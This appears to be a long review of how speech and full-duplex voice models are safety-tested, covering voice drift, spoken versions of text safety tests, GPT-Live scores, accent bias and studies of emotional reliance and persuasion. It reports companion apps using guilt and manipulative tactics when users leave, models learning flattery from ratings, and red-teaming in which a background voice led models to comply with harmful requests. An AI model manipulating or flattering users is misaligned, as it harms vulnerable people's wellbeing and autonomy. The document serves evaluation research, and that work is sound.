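A voice check that compares each utterance with the same speaker's previous one catches sudden changes but can miss slow drift. *SpeechDialogueFactory* (2025), a tool for producing synthetic dialogues, uses this comparison and by default flags a similarity below 0.9. Two embeddings 25 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of about 0.91, which passes. After three such shifts in the same direction, the last utterance is 75 degrees from the first, and their similarity is only 0.26.

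Comparing later speech with the model's first minute avoids this problem, but it would miss a voice that was wrong from the start. For a review, the best reference is a recording the developer has approved. A second comparison with the user's voice, as in Kyutai's test, would distinguish imitation of the user from other drift.

Different embedding programs produce different ranges of scores, so the threshold also has to suit the software. A limit of 0.9 would have flagged all four models in the study by Kim and colleagues even in the second minute. *A Comprehensive Objective Evaluation of Modern Text-to-Speech for Turkish* (2026) found that similarity to the reference declined during long utterances in every synthetic system it tested. Automatic scores can also change during human speech. In the same tests, sound-quality scores for natural speech tended to start low and rise. A developer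 should run the same check on long recordings of the voice actor to learn how much change is normal.

Researchers are still working out which tools judge consistency best. *SpeakerSleuth* (2026) introduced 1,818 human-checked cases for testing both speaker embeddings and AI models that take audio input. Its developers built it because they found no common test for judging a speaker over many turns.

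Even a perfect check of the speaker's identity would miss changes in delivery. In an experiment described in *Style Amnesia* (2025), researchers told speech models to keep one emotion, accent, volume or speed throughout a conversation. Most models followed the instruction less often in later replies than in their first. A pharmacy's calm, unhurried assistant could therefore become brisk or excitable while still sounding like the same person. Speaker embeddings largely ignore such changes by design, so reviewers need a separate check of delivery late in a call.

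### What OpenAI reported for GPT-Live

OpenAI published less about imitation for GPT-Live. After red teaming without the live checks, OpenAI described the results for voice cloning and impersonation as "policy-compliant by default". It gave no figures for how often the model imitated anyone and did not say whether GPT-4o's voice classifier or a successor runs on GPT-Live.

The result is encouraging because it concerns the model's own behaviour, before any other program acts. But a model that refuses every request to copy a voice can still drift into another voice by accident, and OpenAI did not report a separate test for such drift. Since GPT-Live listens while it speaks, and users may talk to it at length, the most useful figures would be its rates of drift and false stops in calls of realistic length.

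### When the model picks its own voice

All these safeguards depend on the developer having approved a voice. *Dessa*, published by the payments company Block in October 2026, introduced a full-duplex model that has no approved voice. Block trained Dessa only on recordings of human conversation, and the model picks "its own voice and personality".

Without an approved voice, the classifier has no preset to compare the model's voice against. The developer could instead use the model's voice in the first few seconds of a call as the reference, and stop the model if its voice later changes or starts to sound like the caller's. This would catch a change during the call, but not a model that sounds like a particular real person from the start.

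A resemblance check before release would not solve the problem either, because the model may produce an unreviewed voice on the next call. The developer could compare each new voice with a list of famous ones during the call, but, like a blocklist for custom voices, this would produce many chance matches and would not protect private individuals whose conversations were in the training data.

Those people have reason for concern because speech models can reproduce recordings from their training data. Kyutai found that an early version of Moshi, at typical settings, repeated the most common clip in its training data in up to 0.19% of attempts. After Kyutai removed duplicate recordings, the model produced no exact repetition of that clip in 100,000 attempts. Kyutai tested for whole passages, so the result does not rule out new sentences in a training speaker's voice.

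Block says that Dessa can run on a powerful laptop. People who run a model on their own computer may be able to remove a separate voice classifier, but a voice learned in training is part of the model itself. A developer would therefore do better to train such a model to use one approved voice, as Kyutai did with Moshi, even though Dessa could then no longer choose its voice.

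## Testing what the model says and how it says it

A model that uses only its approved voice can still give dangerous advice, or give good advice in a tone that undermines it. Developers tested the words first because they could adapt their existing safety tests for text chatbots.

### Text tests read aloud

OpenAI's outside testers for GPT-4o worked in four phases, looking for failures such as prohibited content, conspiracy theories and guesses about who was speaking. OpenAI sometimes replayed their prompts in a range of voices to check whether a safeguard still worked.

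For most of the measurements, OpenAI converted its existing text tests:

1. Take a written prompt, such as a request for help with a crime.
2. Turn it into speech with Voice Engine, OpenAI's voice-cloning model.
3. Play the speech to GPT-4o and transcribe the spoken answer.
4. Run the usual text classifier on the transcript.

This let OpenAI compare the same prompts in text and speech. GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers 95% of the time in text and 93% in speech, and it avoided needless refusals 81% of the time in text and 82% in speech. OpenAI concluded that the refusals it had trained in text carried over to speech.

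*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models from several developers and also found that refusals of harmful requests mostly carried over from text to speech, but protection of secrets did not. When users asked Gemini 3 Pro to repeat, save or reformat credentials such as account numbers, it disclosed them in 23.9% of text tests and 77.7% of tests with clear speech. The researchers counted repeating a credential as a leak even when the user had just supplied it, which is stricter than some phone services need. But the gap between text and speech is large enough that a developer should retest each safeguard in speech.

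OpenAI listed several weaknesses in its method. Equations and code are awkward to read aloud, and if the synthetic reader garbles a prompt, testers may mistake the error for a failure of the model. The synthetic prompts may also not reflect the varied intonation, background noise and overlapping speech in real users' audio.

*Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) makes a stricter comparison, using one neutral American voice for every prompt and scoring only the answers in which the model had understood the request. This isolates the effect of switching from text to speech, but it excludes the cases in which a model misheard, which may matter most to a caller on a bad line.

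### What a transcript leaves out

These invented examples show how an answer could pass a test of its transcript and still be unacceptable:

| Transcript | Sound | Effect on the listener |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure, take the whole packet." | Cheerful instead of sarcastic | A clumsy joke becomes encouragement. |
| "I'm sorry to hear that." | A short laugh in the middle | Sympathy becomes mockery. |
| "Call an ambulance now." | Slow and sleepy | The advice loses its urgency. |
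| "Please hold on a moment." | A siren sound effect afterwards | The caller thinks there is an emergency. |

The same problem affects the filters in the finished product. To block erotic and violent speech, OpenAI ran its text filter on a transcript of the user's request. This filter would catch an explicit request, but not an innocent sentence the model spoke in a sexual tone.

A transcript of the user's speech also leaves out how the user sounds. "I'm fine" means something different when the speaker is crying. Wang and colleagues cite ParaS2S, a benchmark on which speech-to-speech models were largely "tone-deaf" to a user's emotion, sarcasm, age and gender.

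### GPT-Live's two test sets

For GPT-Live, OpenAI built safety tests that start from spoken input instead of reusing tests written for a text chatbot. It calls these voice-native evaluations. The first set uses recordings from people who had agreed to share their voice conversations. OpenAI checked their permissions, removed personal details, transcribed the audio, generated the model's response and scored it for safety.

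OpenAI did not specify whether the model received the original recording or the transcript. If it received the transcript, the set tests the model on how real users phrase things but not on how they sound.

The scores compare GPT-Live with the models behind Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's previous voice feature. Higher is better:

| Real recordings | GPT-Live-1 | Previous model | GPT-Live-1 mini | Previous mini |
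|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Self-harm | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Sexual content | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

For the second set, OpenAI generated difficult prompts from its safety policies, converted them to speech and played them to the models:

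| Synthetic prompts | GPT-Live-1 | Previous model | GPT-Live-1 mini | Previous mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Self-harm | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Sexual content | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Mental health | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Personal data | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Gore | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
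| Hate | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

OpenAI did not define the scores in the GPT-Live card. In an addendum to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI used a measure called "not_unsafe", in which a language model checks whether an answer breaks the relevant policy. If the GPT-Live scores work the same way, a score of 0.97 means that about 3 in 100 answers broke a policy.

### Why the illicit behaviour score rose

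On real recordings about illicit behaviour, the full-size model's score rose from 0.74 to 0.97, so failures fell from 26 in 100 to 3 in 100. The rise is partly due to how OpenAI built each category around cases in which the previous models "were not yet giving ideal responses", which was bound to make those models look worse than they would on ordinary conversations. If OpenAI had picked cases that GPT-Live handled badly, the comparison might have favoured the old model.

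GPT-Live also had new safety training, and OpenAI tested it with delegation switched on, so a stronger text model could handle some requests. OpenAI did not report how much each change contributed.

Choosing cases this way is sensible for checking that known problems are gone, but less useful for finding new ones. A set based on the old model's mistakes may include few cases that reveal mistakes only a full-duplex model can make, such as murmuring agreement at the wrong moment.

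Nor do the scores measure how often GPT-Live fails in use, as OpenAI itself pointed out. To estimate that, a developer needs to know how common the difficult cases are. Suppose that 10,000 of every million conversations involve an illicit request. The model fails on 3% of the hard requests, as in the test, and on 0.1% of the easy ones:

| Hard requests per million conversations | Failures on hard requests | Failures on easy requests | Total |
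|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 15 | 9.5 | About 25 |
| 5,000 | 150 | 5 | 155 |

A score of 0.97 is consistent with either total. OpenAI's monitoring can measure how common violations are in ChatGPT, but OpenAI did not publish those rates in the card.

Small differences between the scores may be due to chance. GPT-Live-1 mini scored 0.95 on sexual content in real recordings, compared with 0.97 for its predecessor. If the category had 300 cases, those scores would mean 15 failures instead of 9, a difference that could easily occur between two equally safe models. OpenAI reported that neither this drop nor the larger one in emotional reliance was statistically significant, but it did not publish the number of cases.

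A developer needs both sets because a model can improve on one and not the other. On mental health, GPT-Live-1 improved from 0.57 to 0.84 on synthetic prompts but stayed at 0.90 on real recordings. OpenAI explained that real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and that some users keep pushing the model towards an unsafe answer. Prompts generated from a policy probably also resemble the examples that developers use to teach that policy. The mini model, which free users get by default, scored lower than GPT-Live-1 on mental health in both sets, so a developer should review it separately.

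### What the red teaming added

OpenAI's testers attacked GPT-Live in three rounds without its live checks. The first round, a baseline, helped OpenAI decide to work first on sexual content, self-harm and emotional reliance. OpenAI wrote that the two later rounds confirmed its fixes were robust, but it did not report how many attacks succeeded.

A developer also needs a round of testing with every safeguard running, because users will have the model in that form. Testers can then find out whether the live checks act quickly enough and whether they cut off people who have done nothing wrong.

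### Noise, echo and interruption

OpenAI reported anecdotal signs that noise, echo and interruptions weakened GPT-4o's safety training, but it published no measurements. Wang and colleagues measured a related effect. When they played a second voice behind the user's, every model they tested sometimes complied with a request that it handled safely without the second voice.

Noise can also prevent a model from understanding the request. In tests that Amazon reported, its Nova 2 Sonic model got 4.6% of the words wrong in short spoken questions and 29.7% in recordings of meetings. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime got 4.3% and 35.9% wrong. A model that misses the "don't" in "don't want to live" can't respond properly, however good its safety training.

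To test for such effects, a developer can play each request twice, once in a quiet room and once with noise, and count how many answers change. Suppose that a model handles 190 of 200 harmful requests safely in quiet and 180 in noise. Behind those totals, 14 answers changed from safe to unsafe and 4 from unsafe to safe. If noise made no difference, each of the 18 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of a split at least this uneven would be:

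2 × (3,060 + 816 + 153 + 18 + 1) ÷ 2^18 ≈ 0.031

The brackets contain the number of ways that 14, 15, 16, 17 or 18 of the changes could go in one direction. The result is below the usual 0.05 threshold, so the noise probably weakened the model. The developer can run the same comparison for echo, a poor phone line and a user who talks over the reply.

### Accents and unequal treatment

OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o worked equally well for different speakers by giving it the same tasks in its own preset voices and in 27 other English voices from a wide range of countries. The model did slightly worse with the 27 voices on four tests of knowledge and common sense, but not significantly so. OpenAI found no overall difference in safety behaviour. But Voice Engine generated all the speech, which may have made it clearer than the original speakers' own speech, and the test covered only English.

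Amazon found a much larger problem in a competitor's model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Live, which got 30.2% of the words wrong in the short spoken questions. The questions include several regional accents of English, and the model wrote some of the speech down in another language, such as Indian English in Hindi. Amazon had a commercial interest in the comparison, but a developer could easily check its own model for the same mistake.

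Leaving out the hardest recordings can also hide a model's poor performance on an accent. Wang and colleagues discarded any synthetic clip in which speech recognition software got more than 5% of the words wrong. This filter removed 9.2% of the clips in African English and 6.8% of those in Indian English, but no more than 5.3% for any variety of Chinese. It was meant to remove bad clips, but it may also have removed good clips in accents that the software handles badly. A developer should have a person who knows the accent listen to such clips before discarding them.

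A model that understands every accent may still treat speakers differently. Wang and colleagues had two voices read identical qualifications and asked models which candidate suited a job better. The only fair answer was that there was no basis for choosing. When the words stated the candidates' gender or another trait, GPT-4o-Audio answered fairly in 51.9% of English tests about competence, and Gemini 3 Pro in 53.2%. When only the sound differed, those figures fell to 20.7% and 4.0%.

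Asking a model to choose between two people probably encourages it to pick one, so these figures exaggerate how often bias would appear in ordinary conversation. They are more relevant to a company that wants a model to interview job applicants.

To find out whether the choices favour one group, the researchers repeated each test with the speakers in the opposite order and calculated a net bias score:

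score = (stereotyped choices − opposite choices) ÷ all answers × 100%

If a model makes the stereotyped choice 60% of the time and the opposite choice 10% of the time, its score is +50%. But a model that makes each choice 35% of the time scores 0, even though 70% of its answers are unfair, so a developer also needs to examine the share of fair answers.

### Guessing who is speaking

A speaking model may be able to recognise a person or guess things about them from their voice. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to name any speaker, even a celebrity, from their voice alone. It could still name a speaker whose identity was clear from the words. For example, it should attribute "four score and seven years ago" to Abraham Lincoln, whoever reads it out.

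OpenAI distinguished between personal traits that a recording can give evidence of and those it can't. GPT-4o should refuse to answer questions about a speaker's intelligence, religion or sexual preference, but it should give a hedged answer about an accent, for example that the person sounds British.

| Share of correct responses | Early GPT-4o | Released GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to identify a speaker by voice | 0.83 | 0.98 |
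| Answers when identification is allowed | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Handles questions about traits correctly | 0.60 | 0.84 |

The released model failed to refuse 2% of the identification requests it should have refused, and wrongly refused 17% of the permitted ones. OpenAI accepted more needless refusals than privacy failures, which is reasonable because a user can look up a quotation but can't undo the exposure of a stranger. The score for traits is harder to interpret because it combines refusing to guess at traits such as intelligence with describing traits such as accent. The 16% error rate could reflect mostly prejudiced guesses or mostly harmless refusals, so a developer should publish the two rates separately.

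OpenAI's testers tried both kinds of request on GPT-Live, but OpenAI published no new scores for them.

### Children's voices and other audible warnings

Sometimes a model needs to notice something about the speaker, such as their age. If an adult asks how to use a power drill, the model should give instructions, but it should tell a young child to fetch an adult. Wang and colleagues tested such cases with synthetic speech, keeping the words the same and changing only the voice or the background sound. They began each test by reminding the model that sound might matter.

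| What the audio revealed | GPT-4o-Audio | Gemini 3 Pro | Text model told in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker is a child | 0% | 39.5% | 92.5% |
| A child is in the background | 0% | 42.5% | 99.5% |
| An angry person is asking about a dangerous tool | 0% | 16.3% | 88.8% |
| The speaker's speech is slurred | 2.7% | 76.1% | 100% |

Each percentage is the share of answers in which the model mentioned the risk and then warned the user or declined. The last column gives the safest result from three text models that received the same request with the risk written out. The leading speech models could usually identify a child's voice when the researchers asked directly, but they didn't use that information when answering a question about something else.

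The researchers repeated four of the tests with human recordings, and the average results changed by only about three percentage points. They did not test GPT-Live, so these scores may not apply to it. They also gave no credit for a safe answer that didn't mention the risk, such as advising everyone to have an adult present when using a drill. That rule doesn't explain GPT-4o-Audio's poor result, because it gave every child only the instructions.

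This test conflicts somewhat with OpenAI's rules on guessing traits. Some adults have high voices, and some people slur their speech because of a stroke or a disability. Telling a 40-year-old woman to ask her parents is insulting, and refusing to help a stroke survivor is discriminatory. In uncertain cases, the model could ask a question or add a precaution that suits everyone. Reviewers should test it with such adults as well as with children.

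The model's own voice can also sound like a child's, which would be unacceptable in a sexual or romantic conversation. OpenAI included a "child-coded voice" in its red teaming of GPT-Live but did not explain whether this meant the user's voice or the model's, and a reviewer should check both.

*ParaBridge* (2026) describes a method for training speech models to act on such cues. Its developers remind a teacher model to listen to the speaker's manner and the background. They test the trained model mostly without this reminder, as in a product where nobody prompts it to notice a child.

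### Stray sounds, wrong words and wrong accents

A model that generates audio directly may produce music, sound effects or gibberish. OpenAI built filters to block music from GPT-4o and, during a limited early release, instructed the model not to sing. OpenAI was mainly worried about copyright, but unexpected singing would also alarm someone calling a crisis line.

A model may also say something different from its own text, an error that is less noticeable. According to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Nova 2*, a May 2026 update reduced such errors in Nova 2 Sonic by 88%, improving the accuracy of spoken codes, prices, addresses and phone numbers. The figure comes from Amazon's internal data, and without the original error rate, customers can't calculate how many errors remain.

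A pharmacy's voice model might say "fifty milligrams" when its text says "fifteen," and the error could be serious. A reviewer who read only the text would miss it. A developer can catch such errors by transcribing the audio with separate speech recognition software and comparing every number and name with the intended text. People should then listen to the mismatches, because the transcription may be wrong. They should also listen to some of the apparent matches, because the software sometimes transcribes gibberish as plausible words.

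Amazon applied the May update automatically to the model that customers were already using. A business that builds on someone else's model should therefore keep its test recordings and rerun them after each update.

A wrong accent also doesn't show up in a transcript. When Amazon tested the original Nova Sonic in British English, it recruited native speakers and told them to consider whether the accent was authentic. Amazon left Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash out of that comparison because it could not get a consistently authentic British accent from the model.

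Success in one language is also weak evidence of success in another. In Amazon's later tests, listeners preferred a male Nova 2 Sonic voice to a GPT-Realtime voice 68.4% of the time in Spanish but only 26.3% in Portuguese.

### What Google and Amazon publish

In its card for Nova Sonic, Amazon makes an unusual commitment to test how the model speaks. Amazon wrote that it assesses whether the rhythm and tone of the speech remain appropriate, and that its red teams look for manipulative uses of tone. It also tests for voice drift, music and unequal treatment by age, gender and accent. But it published no results from any of these tests. For Nova 2, Amazon named several outside companies that tested the models and said it had adapted its automated red teaming to speech, but it again published no safety scores for speech.

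Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) gives detailed scores for the voice model's reasoning and ability to follow instructions, but it describes safety testing only in general terms, with no scores and nothing specific to voice. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite*, the card for a model that answers in text, gives scores for changes in safety, needless refusals and the tone of refusals.

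Google DeepMind was more open about sound in *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), which warns that the translation model's voice may shift after long pauses, that the model may struggle to detect the language of people with non-native accents, and that background noise may cause stray sounds. It gives no rates for these problems either.

| Model | Tests or warnings specific to sound | Safety scores for speech |
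|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | Approved voice, accents, speaker identity, traits | Yes |
| Nova Sonic (2025) | Tone, voice drift, music, unequal treatment | None |
| Nova 2 Sonic (2025) | Red teaming adapted to speech | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (2026) | None described | None |
| GPT-Live (2026) | Impersonation, identity, traits, distorted audio | Yes, for the content of answers |
| Gemini 3.5 Live Translate (2026) | Warnings about shifting voices, accents and noise | None |

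Google and Amazon may have run good tests without publishing the results. A business choosing between these models still can't compare their safety from the cards and would have to run its own tests.

### Judging the audio itself

Independent researchers have produced many audio tests, but most are narrow. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) sorts them by six aspects of trustworthiness, including safety, privacy and fairness. Its table includes six tests from January 2026, none of which covers more than one aspect. *AudioTrust* (2025) is broader, with separate tests of fairness, hallucination, safety, privacy and authentication. Wang and colleagues noted that it uses real recordings but doesn't hold the words fixed while changing one feature of the sound, so it can't show whether the sound caused a failure.

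Even tests that vary the user's voice often judge only the words of the reply. Wang and colleagues used a text model as their judge. They had two other AI models and three people judge a sample of 480 answers as well, and found substantial agreement (0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). That supports their findings about words, but a text model would give a warning the same mark whether it was spoken sincerely or sarcastically.

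*DuplexAct* (2026) introduces a test that includes timing. It checks whether a full-duplex model interrupts a user who is describing something dangerous. An AI judge then decides whether the interruption explained the danger or said what to do instead, because "wait, stop" alone would not help the user. This judge also assesses only the words, so it could approve a useful warning that the model mumbled.

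ParaS2S does assess whether the style of a spoken reply suits the situation, but Wang and colleagues describe its aim as natural and appropriate speech, not safety. A developer that wants to know whether the delivery is safe can run a listening test:

1. Choose situations in which tone matters, such as a refusal, a wrong dose or a distressed caller.
2. Record several replies to each, because the model may deliver the same words differently each time.
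3. Ask one group of people to read the transcripts and another to hear the recordings without reading them.
4. Ask both groups the same specific questions, such as whether the reply made light of the danger.
5. Compare the groups, and have a reviewer listen to every reply on which they differ widely.

If 4% of people who read a reply about an overdose but 30% of those who hear it think it makes light of the danger, the problem is in the delivery. The developer can then use an AI model that accepts audio to screen thousands more replies, if its ratings match the human listeners' ratings on the first batch.

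## Testing for emotional reliance and persuasion

A user may take weeks to become dependent on a model and may never notice that a conversation has changed their mind. To test for either effect, a developer has to study users over time as well as review the model's individual replies.

### Attachment and manipulation

People can grow attached to a model that does nothing improper, even if its developer did not intend them to. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) explains this through attachment theory, which holds that people form bonds with partners they find safe and reliable. A chatbot is available at any hour for little or no money, and users do not have to worry about annoying it.

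*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises an audit of six major companion apps. Five of them used manipulative tactics when users said goodbye, including appeals to guilt, hints that the user would miss something, and role-played physical restraint. These tactics kept people talking significantly longer.

The developer's intentions are a poor guide to which of the two is happening, because a model trained to win high ratings may learn to flatter users or mirror their moods even if nobody intended it. A more practical test is whether the model uses guilt, fear or false claims about its own feelings to influence the user. A reviewer can find that in one recording, whereas researchers must follow the same people for weeks to detect attachment.

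Attachment can also do some good. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), a mostly critical survey, cites a study in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person did. A test should therefore measure whether users end up worse off, not just whether they like the model.

### The trial by MIT and OpenAI

The largest experiment on voice and emotional reliance comes from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 finished. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice with a professional manner, or an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive. They also assigned participants to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their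 choice, which made nine groups of about 109 people.

Participants completed standard questionnaires, in which "emotional dependence" covered distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it, and "problematic use" covered excessive and compulsive use. The table shows how the voice groups' final scores differed from the text group's, adjusted for starting scores, age, gender and time spent with the chatbot. A negative number means that the voice group did better than the text group.

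| Outcome | Scale | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1–4 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Emotional dependence | 1–5 | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Problematic use | 1–5 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

All six differences were statistically significant but small. If the largest, 0.11, is in scale points, it is about 15% of the standard deviation of the first dependence scores (0.73). The engaging voice may also have led people to socialise slightly more with others, though that result was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

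Across all groups, people became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and socialised slightly less. Every participant used a chatbot, so the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or the holidays and season caused these changes.

### How heavy use changed the result

The advantage of voice shrank with longer daily use. When Fang and colleagues allowed the effect of voice to vary with daily use, heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than heavy users of text. Longer daily use was associated with more loneliness, dependence and problematic use, whichever version people used.

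This does not prove that long conversations caused the harm. The researchers assigned the voices at random, but participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may have talked more.

Adjusting for time is also a problem because voice itself affected how long people talked. The text group averaged 4.35 minutes a day, the neutral voice group 5.56 and the engaging voice group 6.16, or 42% more than text. Suppose an engaging voice lowers dependence by 0.11 points among people who talk for the same amount of time, but the extra talking it encourages raises dependence by 0.15. The adjusted result would show the voice reducing dependence, although its users ended up 0.04 points more dependent. A developer should therefore also publish the unadjusted difference between the groups.

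The neutral voice may have done badly because it was cold. It failed to offer support in 12.6% of messages, compared with 8.3% for the engaging voice. But the engaging voice ignored users' boundaries in 14.2% of messages, compared with 3.2% in text, according to an automated classifier. The researchers suggested that the voice system sometimes cut people off before they had worked out what to say. A full-duplex model might interrupt less often, but it would need its own trial to confirm this.

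Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, describe the same trial and reveal other weaknesses. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 61% did not complete the study, and those who left may have reacted differently from those who stayed. The researchers first measured emotional dependence at the end of week one, too late to record any attachment that formed in the first few days. People in the voice groups could still type to ChatGPT because the researchers could not disable typing on the platform.

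The trial also did not isolate the effect of the voice's sound, because the instructions that made one voice engaging and the other neutral changed what the model said as well. Most participants used the chatbot for only a few minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about someone who talks to a companion for hours.

### Emotional use outside the trial

Phang and colleagues also studied how people use ChatGPT when nobody assigns them a version. They ran automated classifiers over 398,707 conversations to find emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the model using a pet name. Most cues appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text.

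In the trial, however, text conversations contained the most emotional cues. The most likely explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice, but in the trial the researchers assigned participants to voice or text. Fang and colleagues added that people may disclose more in text when others could overhear them speaking.

The older, cascaded version of ChatGPT's voice feature produced slightly more emotional cues than the newer speech-to-speech version, so more natural speech did not make conversations more emotional. However, the newer version had only recently launched, and people may not have been used to it.

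Emotional use was concentrated in a small group. Among about 6,000 of the heaviest voice users, most triggered a typical classifier rarely or never. The top tenth triggered the classifiers regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. An average over millions of users would hide these people, so a developer needs to examine its heaviest users separately.

The researchers also surveyed users and received 4,076 replies. Heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to say that a change in its voice or personality would distress them, but only a minority in either group considered it a friend. The sample may not represent voice users well, because people chose whether to answer and the survey appeared on the website, while the voice feature had started on phones.

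### Newer comparisons of voice and text

A test from Microsoft compares speech and text in the same model. Kim, Jagdagdorj and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations*, wrote 38 scripts about conditions such as depression, bereavement and loneliness. Each script has seven turns:

1. In the first three turns, the user asks for information and mentions family, a partner or work.
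2. In the fourth, the user describes trouble with sleep, appetite or work.
3. In the fifth, the user says that they have told nobody else.
4. In the sixth, the user says that this conversation feels different from talking to people.
5. In the seventh, the user asks the model to check in every day or to be their therapist.

A synthetic voice spoke the user's lines, and OpenAI's gpt-realtime answered each script once in speech and once in text. The model accepted the final request in 22 of the 38 spoken conversations and 24 of the 38 written ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.73). More worrying, it accepted more than half of the requests in both forms.

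The voice also became quicker, quieter and lower at the moment of the request, which the researchers interpreted as a move away from warmth. Two people rated 30 of the clips and barely agreed on how warm the voice sounded, with an agreement score of 0.13, where 1 is perfect. A developer therefore needs more than two listeners to judge warmth.

The model was also less accurate in speech, so a user who trusts spoken answers more than written ones would be relying on the less accurate answers. On 500 medical exam questions, it scored 3.4 percentage points lower in speech than in text, and 5.1 points lower when the question began with a remark such as "I'm really scared about this".

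*TANDE* (2026) tested whether signs of listening make people feel closer to an AI avatar. Young adults talked to an avatar that nodded, gave short spoken responses or did neither, and the researchers found no significant difference in rapport, perceived empathy or engagement. They suggested that the avatar's supportive words mattered more, and the same language model produced those in every version. This is mildly reassuring about the "mhmm" of a full-duplex model, but the experiment didn't test the effects of months of use.

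What a model says, how long people talk to it and who they are seem to affect their dependence on it at least as much as whether it uses voice or text. The evidence so far does not support the simple claim that a voice creates more dependence than text, but most of that evidence comes from GPT-4o and other models that are less fluent than GPT-Live.

### How persuasive GPT-4o's voice was

OpenAI tested the persuasiveness of GPT-4o's voice before releasing it in 2024. More than 3,800 people took part, all from US states where forecasters considered the Senate race safe, which reduced the risk of affecting an election. Some listened to a clip recorded by the model or a person, and others had a conversation with the model or a person. OpenAI then measured how much their hypothetical party preferences had changed.

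| Format | Effect of GPT-4o as a share of the human effect |
|---|---|
| Recorded clip | 78% |
| Conversation | 65% |

These percentages use different human baselines, so they do not show that the model's clips were more persuasive than its conversations. If the human conversations moved opinions twice as far as the human clips, the model's conversations would have had the larger effect. OpenAI did not publish the sizes of the human effects.

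In a second survey a week later, OpenAI found an effect of 0.8% for the AI conversations and −0.72% for the AI clips. It did not specify whether these were percentage points or shares of the human effect, but either way the effects had almost disappeared. Participants heard recordings supporting the opposite side only after completing this survey, so the recordings can't explain the fading.

OpenAI rated the voice as a low persuasion risk and text as just inside its medium category. It tested text differently, by comparing the model's articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers, so the two ratings do not show that speech persuades less than writing.

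### Persuasion by newer models

Text models have since become much more persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran almost 19,000 conversations and found that leading models changed people's opinions by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did. The debaters had chosen the issues and been paid to prepare.

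The advantage seems to come from the amount of information the models supply. When the researchers limited a model to about 51 words per message and made it wait about 92 seconds before each reply, it did no better than coached debaters. Speech imposes a similar limit on length. The unrestricted models averaged 294 words per reply, which would take about two minutes to say aloud at 150 words a minute, and few callers would listen for that long. A voice model may therefore lose some of the advantage it has in text, though it can reply in less than 92 seconds.

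*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) tested spoken persuasion using a cascaded system built on an older model, GPT-4o. British participants talked to the system for about ten minutes and could interrupt it. Before and after the conversation, they placed themselves on a scale from 0 (feminism has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far). A control group recorded their own views without talking to a model. In all, 616 people took part.

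| The model's instructions | Change compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Maintain that feminism has not gone far enough | −0.96 |
| Maintain that feminism has gone too far | +0.38 |
| No position | −0.37 |

The researchers gave the model positions to maintain but never told it to persuade anyone. Even the version with no assigned position moved people towards one side. A developer that tests only whether its model follows instructions to persuade would miss this effect.

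Participants were poor judges of how much the model influenced them. They rated all three versions as similarly persuasive, although the versions' effects differed considerably. When the model flattered them or avoided challenging them, they tended to find it more persuasive and enjoy the conversation more, but this did not shift their opinions any further. A satisfaction survey is therefore a poor way to test persuasion.

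Frantzi and colleagues didn't test a text version or follow up later, so their results don't show whether the voice added to the effect or whether the changes lasted. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) had both text and audio groups, and each changed more opinions than a control conversation. But the audio group had only 24 people, who could read a transcript while they listened.

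OpenAI's low rating from 2024 is weak evidence about today's voice models. The safety framework OpenAI applied to GPT-Live covers biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It no longer covers persuasion, and the system card reports no persuasion study.

### GPT-Live-1's emotional reliance score

On real recordings, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 for emotional reliance, compared with 0.88 for the previous model. If the score is the share of acceptable replies, failures rose by half, from 12 to 18 in every 100. OpenAI called the drop slight and not statistically significant, but readers can't judge this without knowing the number of prompts.

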